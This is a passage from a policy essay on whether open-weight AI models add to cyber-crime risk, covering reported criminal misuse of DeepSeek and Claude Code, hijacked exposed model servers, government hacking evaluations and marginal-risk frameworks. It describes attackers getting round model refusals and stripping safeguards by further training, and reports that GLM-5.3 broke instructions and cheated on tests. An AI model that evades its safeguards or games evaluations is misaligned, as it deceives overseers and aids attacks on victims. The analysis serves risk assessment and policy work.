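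CybersecAsia reports that one group used DeepSeek to write exploits and another used it for reconnaissance. A third attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that TeamT5 believes was DeepSeek. But a fourth used Claude Code after breaking into a Taiwanese technology firm. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* notes that TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving Moonshot's more powerful Kimi K3, which TeamT5 believes is too expensive for hackers to run.

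Some attackers use open-weight and closed models in the same operation. The security company Deepwatch summarises an investigation by Hunt.io into suspected Chinese state operators who targeted government systems, supply chains and financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. The operators used DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro for planning, the work most likely to be refused, and Claude Code to carry out the plans. Counting this as either an open-weight or a closed-model attack would therefore be misleading.

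Criminals have also shown interest in GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around the model's refusals. Other researchers told Axios that criminals could run the model privately to write phishing emails and fraud scripts, instead of buying illicit chatbots or stolen access to commercial ones.

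Forum posts are weak evidence of actual crime, because people boast and many who discuss a tool never use it. Baker said that much of the AI-generated malicious code found in real attacks isn't very good, and that most criminals lack the skill to expand their operations with AI as much as they would like.

### Using someone else's copy

Criminals can use an open-weight model without owning a machine that can run it. Many people and companies run models on servers they have left open to the internet, sometimes by accident, and strangers can send requests to those servers.

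The security companies SentinelOne and Censys searched for such servers over 293 days. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,000 of them in 130 countries, although a core of 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. Nearly half could do more than produce text, for example run code or connect to other systems. Many ran versions of Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, which are both open-weight, according to Aaj News' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*.

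The survey found little direct evidence of crime on the 175,000 machines it counted. The researchers could read the standing instructions that owners had given to about a quarter of the models, and they judged that 7.5 percent of those instructions could enable harmful activity, or slightly under 2 percent of all the models observed. The true share could be higher or lower, since the researchers could not see the instructions for the other three quarters. Harmless instructions also do not prevent misuse if a stranger takes over the server.

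Symantec, another security company, found evidence that attackers attempt this by setting up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one group sent the decoy its complete instructions for an attack agent. The group directed the model to find new victims, steal data and install software that generates cryptocurrency, taking up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests, but most came from people or programs checking what was there.

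The decoy carried out none of these instructions, so the case shows what the group intended but not what it achieved elsewhere. Hijacking a server appeals to attackers because the server's owner pays for the computing, the attacker stays anonymous, and no AI company can ban an account. Symantec found that the attackers also tried to reach commercial models with stolen access keys or through companies' paid connections. Hijacking therefore gives criminals a route to closed models too, although the developer can still see the requests and cancel a stolen key.

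### Why many criminals still prefer Claude and ChatGPT

Walton, the Expel analyst, told Axios that hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open-weight models, because those require considerable technical expertise and computing power. Professional fraudsters have the same reasons as small businesses to pay for a service that works immediately.

ThreatDown, a security company, examined AI services advertised to criminals and found that several were mainstream models under another name, Security Buzz reports. A buyer may therefore not know which model is behind the chatbot. Some of the sellers had ordinary-looking websites that appeared in Google's search results. ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* describes a rapidly growing trade in criminal chatbots and stolen AI logins in the first half of 2026. The trade in stolen logins also suggests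 that criminals aren't content with free models, since the logins would otherwise be worth little.

One ransomware attacker boasted to negotiators about using frontier models, according to Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*. The claim deserves some scepticism, because an extortionist has a reason to sound formidable.

TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, seems to disagree with Walton. Li calls DeepSeek "the AI of choice for Chinese hackers" because it is fairly powerful and has weak safeguards. But he also says Western models are highly sought after and just take more effort to misuse, so both researchers think hackers value Claude and ChatGPT. They are probably also describing different groups, since Li's firm follows Chinese hackers, many of them linked to the state, while Walton was talking about cybercriminals in general.

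Walton's two objections also apply mainly to people who run a model themselves. The hacker in Zhuhai avoided both by using DeepSeek's online service, which needs no special hardware. For someone using an online service, how strictly each company polices its customers matters most. Published weights become important when every convenient service refuses to help, or when an attacker needs to be sure that no company is watching.

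Criminals' preference for closed models may not last. Uren argues that the attacker in Addis Ababa could now get the same results from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a private machine, because routine hacking no longer needs a frontier model. This is a prediction, since the attacker didn't use Qwen 3.6. It would be more worrying if closed models had refused many of his requests, but they refused so few that he had little reason to switch.

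### What investigators cannot see

Nearly all of this evidence comes from attacks that somebody noticed and could trace to a model. It therefore overrepresents closed models, because developers have no record of how people use private copies of open-weight models. The victim's security software may detect an intrusion involving either kind, but it usually doesn't identify which model the attacker used.

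A made-up example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose criminals carry out 100 break-ins with closed models and 100 with private copies of open-weight models. Developers' records help investigators identify the model in 40 of the closed-model cases, but they identify it in only four of the others. Published reports would then show ten times as many break-ins with closed models, although criminals had used both equally often.

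Investigators can learn a lot about an attack and still be unable to identify the model used. Sysdig captured hundreds of JadePuffer's commands without learning which model wrote them. In July 2026, attackers used up to eight AI agents against the Taiwanese government and took more than 2,500 personnel records. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that Dream, the Israeli firm that investigated, couldn't determine the model either.

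Hosted services can be almost as opaque when the companies running them publish nothing about misuse. Lee, who works on technology and geopolitics at the Institute for Security and Technology, complains in this opinion piece that Chinese AI companies don't report criminal misuse of their products. DeepSeek could examine the requests it receives and report the misuse it finds. Anthropic reports misuse openly, which makes Claude more prominent in the public record than it would be if every company reported as much.

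Attackers' mistakes provide a partial check, because they can reveal the use of any model without a developer's help. The abandoned session records in the 14-company case revealed the use of Claude and GPT-5.2, and the exposed folder in Zhuhai revealed the use of DeepSeek. Two cases are far too few to estimate what criminals prefer, and careless attackers may not be typical. Someone who can run a large model on private hardware is probably more skilled and less likely to leave such evidence behind.

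## How far do open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking, and is that enough time to prepare?

Open-weight models don't yet hack as well as closed ones. If they did, criminals would have little reason to pay for closed models. In the hacking tests AISI has run since 2023, the most capable models have always been closed, and open-weight models have reached the same level some months later. This delay is the capability gap. For example, if the best open-weight model in June performs as well as the best closed model did in February, the gap is four months.

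In July 2026 AISI put the gap between open-weight and closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Tests since then have given similar figures. Defenders can use the gap as a rough forecast of when anyone may be able to do what the best closed models can do now, using a downloaded model with no developer watching. A well-run organisation can install a fix in much less time than that, but many take longer or never finish.

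### Seventy short tasks and one long attack

AISI uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of short tasks that each need a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, breaking into a website or defeating weak encryption. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could compare new models with older ones. It sorts the tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them.

| Level | Typical experience | Tasks |
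|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model got five attempts at every task. AISI then looked for closed models with a similar success rate and counted the months between release dates. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, performed like Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of four months earlier. It did about as well as they did at all four difficulty levels, including the hardest. DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed like Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

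The second kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model attacks from start to finish without help. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to keep to a plan and recover from its own mistakes for much longer than in a short task.

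Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models even at release. V4-Pro was therefore at least seven months behind the best closed models on this test. The figure of 4 to 7 months fits the best open-weight model better than it fits open-weight models in general.

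AISI gives the range less weight than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it has lost track of its plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. A criminal who spends weeks adapting a model to one kind of job might get better results than AISI did.

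The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's counterpart to AISI. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also places the model's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6, which again makes the gap four months.

It is less certain that the gap has narrowed since 2025. AISI's two estimates overlap, and the newer one comes from only two models, so a single strong release could shift it by months. Other tests do suggest that open-weight models were far behind in late 2025. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November, the model solved 40 percent of the hacking challenges in Cybench, no more than an older DeepSeek model had, while OpenAI's closed GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent.

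### What an attempt costs

A full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open-weight models through other providers, so real costs may differ. On short tasks that both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 completed every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

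An attacker could buy about 71 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run. One of the extra runs may well succeed if the model fails by chance, but they won't help if it gets stuck at the same step every time. Cheap runs suit a criminal who attacks hundreds of badly protected companies and needs to get into only a few.

A gang with one valuable target would gladly pay $85 for a better chance of success, since the median ransom in Verizon's cases was almost $140,000.

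### Kimi K3 and the best American models

Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026, and UK and US government testers examined it together within a week. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies heavily on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test that uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. The model receives a known vulnerability and has to build the most powerful exploit it can, so the test doesn't measure the ability to find new flaws.

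Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The top American models averaged 76.2 percent, as Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported. (In its own assessment, CAISI had given GLM-5.2 only 21.4 percent, so a difference of two or three points on this test may mean little.)

Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for progress towards a complete exploit, but it gained full control in none of the 41 tasks. The best models did so in 20 on average. A partial exploit may still crash a program, but an attacker usually needs a complete one to take over a machine.

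Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Four closed models had already done this, and the two most reliable succeeded in six and seven runs out of ten.

One success in ten could be enough for a criminal who can keep trying. But retrying is easier in The Last Ones than in a real company's network, because the range has no staff looking for intruders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Its designers also built in a route to the end. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability is less certain than those for other models because it comes from ExploitBench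 alone.

The closed models were tested with some safeguards switched off, including those that normally run alongside the model. The results therefore compare the models' capabilities. A criminal may get less from a closed model that refuses or reports the request. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. But closed models' safeguards often fail too, as they did with the attacker in Addis Ababa.

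Open-weight models can be only months behind closed ones and still score less than half as much when closed models improve suddenly. Suppose the best closed model scores 25 percent in February and 75 percent in June. An open-weight model that scores 25 percent in June is four months and 50 points behind. A short gap in months therefore doesn't mean that the two kinds of model are about equally dangerous.

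The security company Irregular found a similar pattern when it ran Kimi K3 on its own machines. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes it as the first open-weight model the company had seen complete one of its multi-stage attack scenarios. No publicly evaluated model had done this by the end of 2025, and closed models first did so in early 2026. But Kimi K3 solved none of Irregular's hardest tasks, which involve open-ended research on real software. Irregular thinks the model has enough security knowledge and mainly lacks the reliability to finish long operations. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's exploit results may also be weak because it was distilled from an American model, but this is only a hypothesis.

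### How big was the Mythos advance?

The sudden improvement came in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model followed the existing trend on short challenges but improved significantly on multi-step attacks. Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating and pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many tests without causing a disaster.

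In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The paper separates finding a vulnerability from building an exploit for it, two skills that people had treated as one in the argument.

The advance in building exploits was real. Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models had looked equal partly because some testers used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both scored near the maximum on several older tests.

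The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws entering public records was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But these organisations were searching much harder. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected defenders early access to the model, with up to $100 million in free use. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

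A test on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, supports that doubt. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's real advantage in this area is that it raises fewer false alarms overall and is better at identifying which flaws are serious. Both save time for the people who check its findings.

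If Epoch AI is right, the main new danger is to organisations that leave known flaws unpatched. Building an exploit used to take skills that few people had, so organisations that were slow to patch had some protection even after a flaw became public. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like these became widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

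### Open-weight models catch up with Mythos

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that it can build complete exploits without human help, which Mythos Preview could do less than six months earlier. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits from that comparison. They also cite CAISI, which doesn't sell models and ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

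Epoch AI's index suggests a slightly longer gap. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced the result in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Epoch AI had put the gap in general ability at only four months on average since January. The two figures cover different periods and use different tests, but they suggest that open-weight models lag further at hacking than at most other tasks.

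Irregular also tested GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed some multi-stage attacks but, in separate evaluations, broke its instructions and cheated to get correct answers. Cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is, but a criminal might not mind, since an attack on a real network has no test rules to break.

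The most recent result concerns Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October and published as open weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June and which is slightly stronger than its predecessor, Mythos Preview. AISI tested both models on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. It concluded that they performed about equally well and that the gap between open and closed models had "broadly held".

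Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the first range in three runs out of ten and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the third and hardest range. These are too few runs to show which model is better. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent, and two in ten with a rate from about 3 to 56 percent. Still, the results make it unlikely that Kimi, the open-weight model, is far behind Mythos 5, the closed one.

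Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If that figure excludes failed runs, and each failed run cost the same, each success on the first range would have cost about $140. Either amount is a tiny fraction of a typical ransom.

Moonshot says it deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges. The reduction may be real even so, since a model can get through a network in other ways, such as with stolen passwords. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further.

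The table brings these estimates together.

| Open-weight model | Tester | Type of test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | The Last Ones | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Several sets of tests | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Epoch AI's index | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI | New ranges | 4 to 5 months |

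In July, AISI warned that its results couldn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the Mythos jump. By November, one open-weight model had largely done so, at least on these ranges. On Epoch AI's trend line, closed models would have reached the level of Mythos Preview in about November, seven months after it appeared. So the best open-weight models may be roughly as capable at hacking as people in early 2026 would have expected the best closed models to be by now.

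### Fixes that take 43 days, and flaws that stay open

Organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a vulnerability fully, up from 32 the year before, according to Help Net Security's coverage of Verizon's breach report. That is between a fifth and just over a third of the four-to-seven-month gap between open-weight and closed models. Even if a software company needed two months to write the fix, a typical customer would have it installed within four months of the flaw's discovery.

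The backlog is another matter, since organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting.

The 43-day median probably covers only the flaws that organisations finished fixing. If it covered all flaws, half would be patched within 43 days, and far more than 26 percent would have a full fix. If so, organisations fully fix 26 of every 100 of these flaws, about 13 of them within 43 days, and leave the other 74 partly or wholly open.

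A longer gap would do little for those 74. If an organisation hasn't fixed a flaw that criminals were already using, its delay doesn't depend on when a better AI model appears. Doubling the gap to 14 months would give more time to organisations that are working through a queue of fixes, but it wouldn't help those that haven't started.

Some weaknesses also have no patch to install. Verizon found that when companies' suppliers and other outside partners had weak passwords or gave users too much access, half of these problems took almost eight months to fix, which is longer than open-weight models trail closed ones. Only 23 percent of the partners had fully fixed cloud accounts that lacked an extra login check, such as a code sent to a phone. An AI system that gets into a network can use these openings without an exploit.

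Patching has become slower, which Verizon blames mainly on a steep rise in the number of vulnerabilities that makes it harder for organisations to decide which to fix first. Its data end before the surge in discoveries that Epoch AI recorded. Defenders who use AI to find flaws during the gap therefore also give organisations more fixes to install. A large software company can probably keep up, but a small hospital with two technicians may fall further behind even though the software it uses is getting safer.

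The gap also gives no protection against what open-weight models can already do. Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser, which has about 200 million users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that the model could compromise six recent versions of Firefox using fixes that Mozilla, the browser's developer, had published but not yet delivered to users. An attacker could have read victims' files and stolen their saved passwords just by getting them to load a web page. The test used about $1,000 of computing.

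This was an experiment, and nobody attacked real users. But in a real attack, customers couldn't protect themselves by patching promptly, because the fix would be public before it reached them. Only the developer can shorten that delay, for example by shipping a fix as soon as it becomes public. The delay determines how much time attackers have, however far open-weight models trail closed ones.

### The next few months

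Closed models have meanwhile improved again. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, succeeded in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 also failed to solve Zero Energy.

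GPT-6 Astra already led Epoch AI's general index by October 23, Mantell and Stewart noted. If open-weight models take the usual 4 to 7 months to catch up, one could solve Zero Energy between late February and late May 2027, or sooner if the count starts from an earlier date. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027, Martin reports. The February-to-May estimate assumes that the gap will hold through another sudden jump, so it could be too early or too late.

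A company that learns in December 2026 that it is missing a patch, and takes the typical 43 days to install it, will be done by early February. If it instead finds a weak password at a supplier, and the supplier moves at the pace Verizon measured, there is about an even chance that the problem will be fixed by August 2027.

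## Does publishing a model's weights add to the risk?

By late 2026, anyone could download a model that could do some of the hacking only closed models had managed that spring. How much extra crime this causes depends on what criminals would have done without the model. Some would have used a closed model, some an older open-weight model, and some no AI at all. A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond these alternatives.

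### A test in six steps

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a six-step method for assessing marginal risk. They applied it to threats including the use of open-weight models to search software for vulnerabilities automatically.

1. Define the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they ranged from lone hackers to states. Writing malicious software would be a separate threat with its own analysis.
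2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models. Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws, some of them free. An attacker also needs only one flaw, while a defender has to worry about all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies use several layers of security, search their own software for flaws, and pay outsiders who report them.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had successfully automated the search with one. They also doubted that the developer of a closed model could reliably spot this misuse, because looking for flaws is often legitimate work.
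5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any added risk. They can use the same models, and they have better access to their own systems than an attacker does.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep their access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically favour attackers.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. Using the same six steps, they reached the opposite conclusion about faked sexual images of real people. Open-weight image models had made these images much easier for non-experts to produce, many of the models ran on a phone, and good defences were hard to find.

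Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. This helps explain why researchers kept disagreeing without addressing each other's claims. One group would show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses, and another would reply that the same information is on the internet. Both could be right, because the first had identified a threat and the second was describing the risk that already existed.

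How much risk a new open-weight model adds also depends on what it is compared with. It may add a great deal to what a criminal could do with a search engine, much less to what they could do with a closed model, and almost nothing to what they could do with an open-weight model released a month earlier.

The low rating for vulnerability searches is now nearly three years old, and its assumptions look weaker. Many organisations fail to fix even the flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so they aren't making good use of the tools they have. Models have also become much better at building exploits. But that improvement alone doesn't show that publishing weights adds a large marginal risk, and the evidence is still thin. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations of open-weight models still don't compare them systematically with the alternatives, and Casper and colleagues list the risk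 that open-weight models add over closed ones as an open question.

Even a complete assessment wouldn't be enough to decide whether to publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their test leaves out the benefits of release, the downsides of not releasing, and dangers nobody has thought of yet. They also exclude scenarios in which an AI system takes control.

### Why the US government chose to wait in 2024

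The US government faced the same shortage of evidence after President Biden ordered a study of open-weight models in October 2023. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, carried out the study and published its report in July 2024. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, measure how far open-weight models trailed closed ones, and stay ready to act.

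NTIA counted a danger as a marginal risk of open weights only if it was greater than the danger from closed weights, from other technology, and from weights already in circulation. It included the last comparison because no rule can recall those weights. NTIA added that the existence of one unsafe open-weight model doesn't make it wise to publish another.

The agency also saw a flaw in waiting for evidence. Researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so they might prove that a model is too dangerous to publish only after it has been published.

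Governments have since become quicker at testing models. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in the month of its release. UK AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3 during the 11 days between its launch as a service and the date Moonshot had set for publishing the weights. Governments can therefore gather evidence about a model before its weights are published, at least when the developer offers it as a service first. But neither government could order Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, to withhold the weights.

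The developers have changed too. NTIA named seven organisations that published weights, five of them American and none Chinese. Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. A rule covering only American developers would have applied to much of the field in 2024 but would miss most of the leading models today. The question of restrictions has become more pressing in Washington, where Kimi K3's debut prompted an industry letter against them, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

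In 2024 NTIA thought that, in the near term, open weights might help cyber attackers most with phishing and other deception. It also doubted that hackers would bother to rebuild their methods around the models. Kimi K3 has since completed an attack on a simulated company network from start to finish, and at least one hacker has handed whole operations to DeepSeek, though without success. This is the kind of evidence NTIA wanted the government to watch for, and it doesn't make the 2024 decision a mistake.

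### One thousand attacks

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks in a year with a newly published model. Some of these attacks would have happened and succeeded anyway, with a closed model or older tools. Defenders also use the new model, and it helps them stop 150 attacks that they couldn't have stopped otherwise.

| | Closed models poorly guarded | Closed models well guarded |
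|---|---|---|
| Attacks with the published model | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would have used a closed model instead | 700 | 200 |
| Would have used older tools instead | 200 | 200 |
| Would not have happened | 100 | 600 |
| Stopped only because defenders have the published model | 150 | 150 |
| Change in successful attacks | 50 fewer | 450 more |

If closed models are poorly guarded, 900 of the 1,000 attacks would have happened without the release. With the release, criminals use the model to attempt all 1,000, but defenders stop 150, so 850 succeed. In this case, publishing the weights reduces crime slightly, from 900 attacks to 850.

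If closed models are well guarded, only 400 attacks would happen without the release, and still 850 succeed with it. The published model and its users are the same in both columns, so the difference between the columns comes entirely from how well other companies protect their own products.

Releasing a model's weights changes the number of successful attacks by the number that would not have happened without the release, minus the number that defenders stop only because of it. You can't work out either number from a headline reporting that criminals used an open-weight model 1,000 times.

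The estimate of 450 added successful attacks is probably too high, because some of the criminals whom closed models turn away would find another way to attack. In this example, good safeguards deter 500 more attackers than poor ones. If 300 of them fell back on an older open-weight model, the release would add 150 successful attacks instead of 450.

The number of attacks also doesn't measure how much damage each one does. If a better model lets criminals take $50,000 instead of $30,000 in each of 100 attacks that would have happened anyway, its release adds $2 million in losses even though the number of attacks stays the same.

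Real closed models fall between the two columns. Their safeguards did almost nothing to stop the attacker in Addis Ababa, which is close to poorly guarded, while Claude's safeguards held up better in Anthropic's more recent tests. But a criminal whom Claude refuses can go to a less strict online service, as the hacker in Zhuhai probably did, so the right-hand column doesn't describe a world where only one or two companies have strong safeguards.

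The 150 attacks that defenders stop are even harder to estimate. A large bank with access to a better closed model may gain nothing from the published one. But NTIA pointed out that open-weight models help defenders who can't send sensitive data to an outside company. A small organisation may also want a cheaper tool.

Defenders may also gain much less against other threats. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, questioned the idea that better models will always help defenders more than attackers. In biology, he said, a capable model might speed up an attack, while a defence such as developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. The 150 might then be close to zero. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit from limits on open ones, but Amodei asked for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and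 said he did not want a ban.

### Can criminals just use something else?

AISI argues that publishing the weights of a model that is good at hacking creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", because the developer permanently gives up most of its safeguards. Open-weight models are also cheap to run.

Uren thinks release matters much less, because ordinary hacking no longer needs a frontier model and closed models do so little to stop criminals. In his view, tougher safeguards won't solve this, because a criminal's request can differ from a security tester's only in the intention behind it. He thinks keeping dangerous models from criminals is hopeless and wants governments to focus on making computer systems harder to attack.

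The point about ordinary hacking is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one Uren draws. If a free model that runs on a private machine is good enough for everyday break-ins, the next release may add little to that kind of crime. That doesn't show that earlier releases added little, because they may be the reason attackers no longer need a frontier model.

Closed models are also misused, but their developers get more than one chance to prevent it. Anthropic missed a good deal of abuse but still banned the 832 accounts in its study. Suppose closed models are poorly guarded this year, so publishing the model in the example leads to 50 fewer successful attacks. If the developers of closed models fix their safeguards next year, criminals who would then be blocked can keep using the published model, and the effect of publishing it moves towards 450 more successful attacks. So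 an assessment that was correct on the day of release can become wrong even though the model hasn't changed.

Time also helps defenders. A published model doesn't change unless someone trains it further, while software developers keep fixing the flaws it can exploit. An old model might be of little use against a well-maintained network in 2028, but it would still work against companies that never install the fixes.

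The same issue of Uren's newsletter has some evidence on whether temporary obstacles are worthwhile. It describes Operation Endgame, an international police campaign against the services that criminals use to spread malicious software. Police disrupted one of them, Bumblebee, in May 2024, but it returned by October. Still, the security company Proofpoint found that these operations forced criminals to spend time and effort rebuilding their methods, and made some sellers more careful about their customers. When services came back, the police sometimes disrupted them again.

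An AI company can likewise ban a criminal, and ban them again when they return under another name. Each ban may last only a week, but the repeated interruptions waste the criminal's time and money. Nobody can remotely interrupt the use of a private copy of a model in this way, which is a good reason to take AISI's point about irreversibility seriously even if most bans eventually fail.

The argument from price is weaker because DeepSeek could charge the same low price for V4-Pro without publishing its weights. Publishing the weights probably lowers prices further, since any hosting company can then offer the model, but some of the saving comes from the model itself being cheaper.

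Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, suggests that restrictions could even increase the risk. If people lose access to open-weight models and have no supervised alternative, Gomes expects some to turn to informal channels or to foreign providers with less oversight, where the authorities would see less of what they do. Gomes thinks that offering monitored, subsidised computing alongside a restriction would keep more users visible to the authorities, though not those determined to hide. Gomes prefers to leave weights widely available and build checks into the chips that run them, but older chips without these checks would stay in use for years.

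The evidence for this displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in less than a year. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that their employees were using forbidden AI tools. People do get round restrictions, but neither case involves criminals who have lost access to a model's weights. Smuggling and searching for another supplier also take effort, so some people will give up. In the example, good safeguards turned away 500 attackers, of whom 300 found an older model and 200 stopped. Displacement of that size makes a restriction less useful, but the restriction would do more harm than good only if displacement made those 300 attackers considerably more harmful.

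Gomes has a stronger point about closed models that customers can train further. Researchers have used additional training to remove the safeguards from Llama 2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed one. Keeping the weights closed therefore doesn't protect a model's safeguards if the developer sells this kind of access carelessly. But the developer can screen the training material that customers submit, as NTIA noted, and can stop offering the service.

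Gomes is also concerned with people the marginal-risk test leaves out. Only 39 countries host public cloud computing centres, and only 30 of those have the specialised chips AI needs. For much of the rest of the world, adapting a downloaded model is one of the few ways to avoid depending on a foreign company. A government could accept every number in the table's right-hand column and still decide that this benefit is worth the additional crime.

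### What studies of single releases found

OpenAI carried out an unusually thorough study of marginal risk before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that a skilled attacker with a large budget would alter the model, so they tested a version they had made as dangerous as they could in hacking and biology.

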